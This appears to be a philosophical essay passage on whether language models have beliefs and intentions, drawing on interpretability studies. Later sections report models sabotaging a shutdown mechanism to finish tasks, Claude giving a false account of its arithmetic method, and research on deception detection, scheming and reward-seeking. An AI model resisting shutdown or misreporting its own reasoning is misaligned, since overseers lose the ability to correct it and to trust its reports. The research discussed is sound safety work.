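Regulation may also help to justify blame, although Strawson saw a difficulty. Some philosophers defended punishment and condemnation on the grounds that these practices influence behaviour in useful ways. Strawson had an imagined critic reply that this is "not even the right sort of basis" for the practices as people understand them. Ben resents Anna because she let him down, not in order to improve her. McGeer (2014) nevertheless reads Strawson as partly a consequentialist, someone who judges practices by their effects. The two ideas are compatible if Ben resents Anna for what she did, while people keep the practice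 of resentment partly because of what it does for their relationships.

### Whether this answers the fallback argument

If people use intentional descriptions to hold one another to standards, then they have a reason to talk about intentions besides being unable to trace the causes, and the argument's first premise leaves this out. Even if Ben had a complete account of Anna's brain and could predict from it on Monday that she wouldn't pay, he would still want to hold her to her promise, and he might remind her of it on Tuesday.

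A defender of the fallback argument can reply that this changes the subject, because the argument was about which description of Anna to accept. A useful practice may rest on a false description, as when parents get children to behave by telling them that Father Christmas is watching. With complete causal knowledge, Ben might not even need the practice, since he could alter Anna's brain to make her pay.

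Altering Anna's brain would secure the money, but if Ben reminds her instead, she can answer him. She may tell him that she paid his brother on Monday, as he had asked, and then Ben has to change his mind. Someone who controls another person directly gets no such correction, and has taken the objective attitude in its most extreme form. Causal knowledge alone can't settle whether people should prefer to be reasoned with, because that is a question about values.

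The comparison with Father Christmas also fails. Children behave whether or not he exists, but reminding Anna of her intention works only if something in her responds to what she has said, to the reasons she hears and to the day of the week. If the practice succeeds, her behaviour has a regularity that "she intends to repay him" describes, and her upbringing explains why. Bennett required some reason why many different mechanisms serve the same goal, and her upbringing supplies one. Anna may repay Ben in cash, by bank transfer or by buying his dinner, and all three serve the same goal because she has learned to do what she said she would. A causal history of her brain would have to include that training, so it would help to explain why the description is true.

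This answer covers only those who can respond to such demands. Theriault and Young describe the 1997 match between the world chess champion Garry Kasparov and the computer Deep Blue. Kasparov had previously beaten the machine by using what he knew of its design, but near the end of the first game it made a bizarre rook move that he could not explain. He began to suspect that it could calculate much further ahead than he had thought, and soon accused its maker, IBM, of secretly letting a grandmaster choose its moves. The move was random and caused by a bug. Kasparov used intentional description to predict the machine, but he directed his accusation at people. Nobody reproached Deep Blue for the bug, and IBM's engineers fixed it overnight. For machines like this, and for most animals, a defence of intentional description has to rest on prediction and explanation.

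The student is different, because his teacher can make demands on him and he can try to meet them. If she learns that he loses track of an essay after ten minutes, it makes no sense to blame him for not writing for an hour. But she can ask him to write for ten minutes, to tell her when he gets stuck and to keep their appointment the next day. Because she knows the causes, she knows which demands he can meet. If she followed Bakker's rule and stopped making demands, she would also stop helping him learn to finish what he intends to write.

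## Language models whose workings can be inspected

People rarely hold a language model to its promises, so anyone who says that a model believes or wants something must justify the description by what it predicts or explains. Language models are also the closest real case to the one imagined in the fallback argument, because they can talk and every causal detail of how they do so is on record.

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, split into words and parts of words called tokens, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by having the model predict the next token in vast amounts of text and correcting them slightly after each attempt. Most developers then train the model further to give answers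 that people prefer. Anyone who has the weights can read every number in the calculation, or change one partway through and see how the output changes.

However, a complete record is not an explanation. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a theory built from the weights would be a catalogue of billions of facts, such as that the connection between two particular units has a strength of 0.95423. Predicting anything from this catalogue would require running the model, and each run would show only what the model does with one input. Worden thinks that even a superintelligent AI could not do better. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, are less pessimistic but describe the same puzzle. Researchers know the hardware, the sequence of calculations and the training objective, yet cannot predict many of the models' abilities from them.

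### The argument that a model only predicts words

Many people conclude that a language model believes nothing because it is trained only to predict the next word. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan makes a careful version of this argument in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He distinguishes the bare model, which only calculates probabilities, from the chatbot that developers build around it. In his view, someone who gives the bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is asking which words are likely to come next, given the text that people have written, even if she thinks she is asking about history. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "little star" is a good answer if she types "Twinkle twinkle".

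Shanahan concludes that knowing which word is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He thinks that it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole chatbot has beliefs, but that a simple one has none in the full sense. The simple chatbots he had in mind could not check anything, whereas a person who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look it up or ask somebody who has been there, and will change the answer if it was wrong.

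He also considered the reply that training might have produced mechanisms inside the model that deserve to be called beliefs. He answered that such mechanisms could not be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, whatever they were, because the model has nothing outside its text to compare the sentence with. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A system has beliefs about the world only if it can check what it says against the world, or against some other outside standard.
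2. A bare language model can only calculate which words are likely to follow which.
3. A bare language model therefore has no beliefs, however it makes the calculation.

Part of Shanahan's argument resembles the fallback argument. He says that when people say a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, they are using shorthand for processes "whose details we don't know or care about". When he asks whether something "really" has beliefs, he means whether we would still want to use the word "belief" after learning more about that thing. But he withholds the word from a simple chatbot because the chatbot lacks an ability that believers have. Knowing how it works only helps us notice that it lacks this ability.

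Two years later, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejected the reading that a model is "just" a next-word predictor and so can never have beliefs. He said his question had always been when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks the word originally belongs to situations like that of someone who checks whether a pot is full of water and then changes what she says or does. A chatbot that only exchanges text is very different from that person. A system that can also process images, retrieve web pages or run programs is closer, and one that controls a robot is closer still. He thinks the word needs fewer caveats at each step.

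Many current systems can do some of these things. A coding agent, for example, may report that a file exists, look for it, find it missing and change its plan. This is much like going to look at the pot, so the 2022 argument applies to far fewer systems now than it did then.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further for "language agents", programs that store sentences in a memory and use a language model to decide what to do based on them. The paper argues that language agents satisfy Fodor's theory that beliefs are sentence-like representations, since their stored sentences have meanings and affect their actions, and their language of thought is English. It finds that a wide range of other theories also allow such systems to have beliefs and desires. A possible exception is psychofunctionalism, which defines mental states by the roles they play in the best scientific account of human minds. If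 Fodor's theory is right, someone who traced every cause of a language agent's behaviour would find its beliefs among them, stored as English sentences.

### Describing the same system at a lower level

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) reply to the slogan that models only predict words. They identify a "Redescription Fallacy", which is to argue that a system cannot have some mental capacity because its operations can be described in simpler, non-mental terms. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is just hammers hitting strings, and a brain could not think because it is just neurons firing. The simpler description counts against the capacity only if there is evidence that a system of that kind cannot have it. They think this usually depends on what the model has learned, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

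The training objective is a poor guide to what a model has learned. Keller and Eisenmann compare training to evolution, which selects for little besides survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. A language model might have to continue the record of a game between two strong chess players. Their next move will usually be a good one, so a model that could work out good moves would predict better than one that had only learned which moves are common. Both could be described as predicting the next word, though they would do it in different ways.

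Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accept that engineers build and train the models to predict tokens, but object to the word "just". *Making the “stance” explicit*, a blog post, explains the problem with "just" in Dennett's terms. Calling GPT a text predictor correctly describes, from the design stance, what its designers trained it to do. Saying it is "just" a text predictor adds the claim that no other stance would be useful, and the speaker has given no argument for that claim.

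Shanahan's argument withstands this reply better than the slogan does, because he names something the simple chatbot lacks. His weakest step is the claim that nothing inside a bare model can be sensitive to truth. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment by Bürger and colleagues, who recorded the activity inside a small model, Llama-3-8B, as it processed true and false statements. A simple classifier using only this activity distinguished new true statements from false ones 94% of the time. Shanahan could answer that the model has learned which statements people treat as true but still cannot check any of them. The classifier might also have found a difference that does not affect what the model writes. To rule that out, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

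### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They describe its activity in terms of "features", patterns that often correspond to something people can recognise, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They trained a more easily interpreted copy of parts of the model, which used 30 million features, and traced how these features affected one another. They then suppressed or added features in the original model to test whether it worked the same way as the copy.

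In one test, researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A system that planned only one word ahead would not have selected a rhyme until it reached the end of the line.

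When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. In one of these poems, the first line mentioned the moon's "gentle light", and the model originally wrote a second line ending in "night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes, although the words before "green" lead up to it. In the rabbit couplet, changing the planned word affected the second line only when the change was made at the line break.

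These results support the intentional description that the model had chosen "rabbit" in advance and was writing towards it. The words it used on the way varied from poem to poem but led to the same endpoint, which is the kind of grouping that Bennett's unity condition requires. Here the researchers confirmed the description by finding the mechanism. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* contrasted the finding with the common view that language models are sophisticated autocomplete. The finding does not refute Shanahan, though, since a model can plan a rhyme without checking anything against the world.

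Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they studied, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some of the plans. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. "Planning" here means that a state corresponding to the end of the line affects the words that lead up to it, and the experiments do not show that the model wanted to write a good poem.

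### States that one can swap

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if memory works like their small network, people have no beliefs, because the network stored no piece of information separately. Lindsey and colleagues found something closer to a separate state in Claude, which completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. One can therefore ask which route produced an answer, as people ask which of Inspector Clouseau's two beliefs led him to suspect the butler.

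The Texas features are active only while the model is processing the sentence, whereas a person can believe for years that Dallas is in Texas. The experiment shows that a temporary thought-like state can have its own effects, but not how the weights store the lasting information.

Another experiment tested how widely such states are shared. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used many of the same features in each language. They then replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", taken from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. In Block's lookup-table machine, by contrast, changing one stored reply leaves all the others unchanged.

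The same study includes a case where an intentional description fails. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one set of features computes a rough total of around 92, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children are taught to do in school. A description of the model's reasoning based on that account would be wrong. As with Dennett's mathematicians, anyone could have predicted the answer without knowing the method.

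These findings also count against Worden's claim that a theory of a neural network can only be a catalogue of unrelated facts. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a table of astronomical measurements and worked out the year of a journal from its volume number. A researcher who knows this can make predictions about texts she has not tried. She still cannot guarantee that the model will never make a dangerous mistake, and Worden thinks engineers need that guarantee.

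### The model that seemed to resist being shut down

In other cases, closer study has weakened an intentional description, such as the idea that some models resist shutdown because they want to survive. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, and OpenAI's o3 sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

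Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, studied the same behaviour in the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read the reasoning that it wrote before acting and found that whenever it failed to comply after a warning, it had written that it needed to finish the maths problems or save its progress. They suspected that the instructions left unclear which task came first, so they varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times:

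| Situation | How often Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told that a shutdown message may come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Told that complying takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| Told this, and also that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The researchers counted every run in which the model did not comply at once as a failure, so the 93% failure rate in the first row includes harmless actions such as submitting its answers early. The model always complied in the fourth situation, where a model that wanted to survive should have resisted most. With the clearer instructions, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs of each version.

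Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the behaviour to a wish to survive. They agreed that much of it came from something like a drive to complete the task, but disagreed that clear instructions always solve the problem. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that telling models to prioritise allowing the shutdown over "literally any other instruction" reduced resistance but did not end it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than their own. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several of which sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete a simple task. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put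 their standing instructions.

Critics of Google DeepMind's study objected that a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is following the reasoning that safety researchers worry about, because shutdown would interfere with almost any task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not rule out that the model has a mild preference for survival, but they argue that its behaviour depends too much on the wording of the instructions for this test to detect one.

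"It wants to survive" gave way to another intentional description, that the model was trying to finish the problems and did not know which instruction came first. The fallback argument would have led us to expect an account of the mechanism instead. The researchers also reached the new description by ordinary intentional methods. They read what the model wrote, guessed what it was trying to do and changed what it had been told, without tracing any features.

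### Why beliefs and goals are hard to pin down

Other cases remain unresolved. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) asked how researchers could tell whether a deception detector works. They would need examples in which a model was certainly trying to deceive someone and examples in which it certainly was not. Deceiving someone means trying to give them a false belief for some purpose, so labelling an example requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

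The paper adopts Dennett's view of belief. Knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps an observer work out the third. A dog's owner is fairly sure what dogs want, so if her hungry dog ignores a closed cupboard with food inside, she can infer that it does not know the food is there. Researchers can see what a language model does but are often unsure both what it believes and what it wants, so many combinations of beliefs and desires could explain its actions.

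Models also respond to descriptions of a situation by playing a part in it. In one honesty test, the instructions tell the model that it is a secret agent guarding classified documents and imply that it should hide a security breach. The President then asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini said they were, but it also wrote that it snapped to attention, and it described the look on its own face. The test scores this as a lie. Smith and colleagues think it looks more like fiction, whose author deceives nobody. When they asked Gemini who was likely to have written the instructions, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

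In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. Gemini then said that it was Qwen, which might be a lie, a performance or a mistake. To find out which, they told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. It almost always gave its real identity after scenarios like the one with the secret agent, but rarely did after the instruction that it was Qwen. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect. They conclude that the original instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was honest.

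Follow-up questions can thus distinguish between descriptions that fit the first answer equally well, much as Bennett's tests distinguish an animal that avoids leopards from one that reacts to a smell. But they are least reliable in the cases that matter most, because a model that was keeping up a lie might also lie in its answers to them. The best evidence that a person is being deceitful is often that their actions contradict their words. A chatbot produces only words, so Smith and colleagues recommend studying agents that do things such as edit files.

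Full access to the mechanism might not settle the matter either. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another piece's attack. An opponent can use this habit to predict the program's moves even if nothing inside it represents discovered attacks. The program may find each one through a separate search for the best move. A model's deceptions could similarly form a pattern without sharing any internal state that a detector could find.

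*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader criticism of research into "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that conflict with what people want. It compares this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. In the best-known case, the psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, then studied films of their conversations and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

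They also criticize mentalistic wording. A scientist who reports that a model "schemed" has already ascribed a hidden goal to it, which is what her experiment was supposed to establish. This is a reason to test such descriptions against simpler ones, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did, but it does not imply that all of them will fail. Researchers have not yet agreed on what evidence would show that a model was scheming.

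### Looking for attitudes inside the mechanism

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers look for beliefs and desires in the mechanism. He starts from the fact that people explain one another by their attitudes to propositions. From a feature for Texas, researchers can tell that the model is processing something about Texas, but not whether it believes that Dallas is in Texas, wants that to be true or is supposing it for a story. Knowing the attitude would help to settle whether Gemini was lying to the President or playing a part.

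Chalmers's central challenge is to build a "thought logging" system. It would take the facts about a model's algorithm, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and list all the model's attitudes as they change. For the couplet, a log might record that the model believes the first line ends in "grab it" and intends to end the second with "rabbit". An extended version, "mechanism logging", would also record which internal mechanism is responsible for each attitude. Chalmers allows that a model may have attitudes that humans do not. He points out that no such log exists even for people, whose attitudes we mostly infer from their behaviour.

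If researchers could build such a log, they would be deriving intentional descriptions from causal data, so the two could hardly be rivals. But the log might list one belief or several, depending on how researchers divided the network into parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the common assumption that there is one correct way to divide a network. Depending on the settings they choose, researchers may find one broad feature or several narrower ones. The paper compares this to biology, where scientists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real mechanism.

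People's beliefs are also imprecise in this way. Smith and colleagues remark that someone who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. A log that left such details open could still be accurate.

Anthropic's later paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) concludes that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If so, the task may be easier, because researchers may find states that work like beliefs and intentions in a limited part of the model's activity. The addition experiment suggests that much of the rest will not match anything the model says about itself.

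### Giving a model beliefs to find out what it wants

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to infer a model's goals by setting its beliefs. They wanted to know whether a model was trying to please its grader, the system that scores its answers during reinforcement learning, or to help the people it works for. These goals usually lead to the same behaviour, since developers try to reward helpful answers.

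The researchers changed what the model believed by training it further on invented documents. Suppose the documents state that the grader prefers one way of writing a piece of code, and the model starts to write it that way. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users want the same thing. The documents therefore have to give the grader and the users opposite preferences:

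| What the documents state | What the model writes | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The grader prefers style A | Style A | It may be serving either |
| The grader prefers A and users prefer B | Style A | It is pursuing the grader's approval |
| The grader prefers A and users prefer B | Style B | It is serving the users |

The method resembles the experiment in which researchers moved the cheese to find out what a mouse wanted, but it changes the model's beliefs instead of its surroundings. It also treats beliefs as causes in the interventionist sense. Højmark and colleagues suggest that researchers could use it to measure many other dispositions that are hard to test because a model may notice it is being evaluated.

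Any conclusion depends on whether the invented documents changed the model's beliefs. Smith and colleagues had warned that such training sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible, and that a model may treat the new information as part of a role. Researchers have to test for the instilled belief as they would for any other. If the documents changed the model's beliefs about its grader but not about users, style A would no longer show which of them it was serving.

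The experiment would be hard to describe without intentional terms. Saying only that training on certain documents made certain tokens more likely would not explain why the researchers chose opposite preferences, or what they expected the model to do with a kind of task the documents never mentioned.

### Full explanations and descriptions in words

Keller and Eisenmann conclude that such research is still far from making language models fully understandable. Lindsey and colleagues write that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of Claude's mechanisms. They label a feature in ordinary words after looking at passages where it is active, then group features with related meanings into simplified diagrams. They call the labels very rough interpretations that miss considerable detail.

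A defender of the fallback argument can find support here. Researchers with full access to a model's causes still describe what it does as planning or reasoning, and they have no full mechanistic account to use instead, as we would expect if the first premise is true. If they later had a mechanistic account they could use, they might need such words less.

But these researchers already have all the causal data. They lack a summary of those billions of numbers that a person can understand and apply to new cases, and more measurement would not provide one. Such a summary would have to leave out most of the numbers and describe what the rest do. The best summary so far of the states that guided the couplet is that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit".

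Descriptions based on features also differ from the intentional descriptions in the argument. C, the chess player in Turing's experiment, guessed at his opponent's thoughts because he could not see the rules that produced the moves. Researchers who trace features start from the activity that produces the model's words, so they can use what they learn about the causes to correct a description as well as to replace it. They can test a description by changing the activity it refers to and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies. The claim that Claude had planned its rhyme passed such a test, while tracing the features involved in 36 + 59 showed that Claude's own account of its method was wrong.
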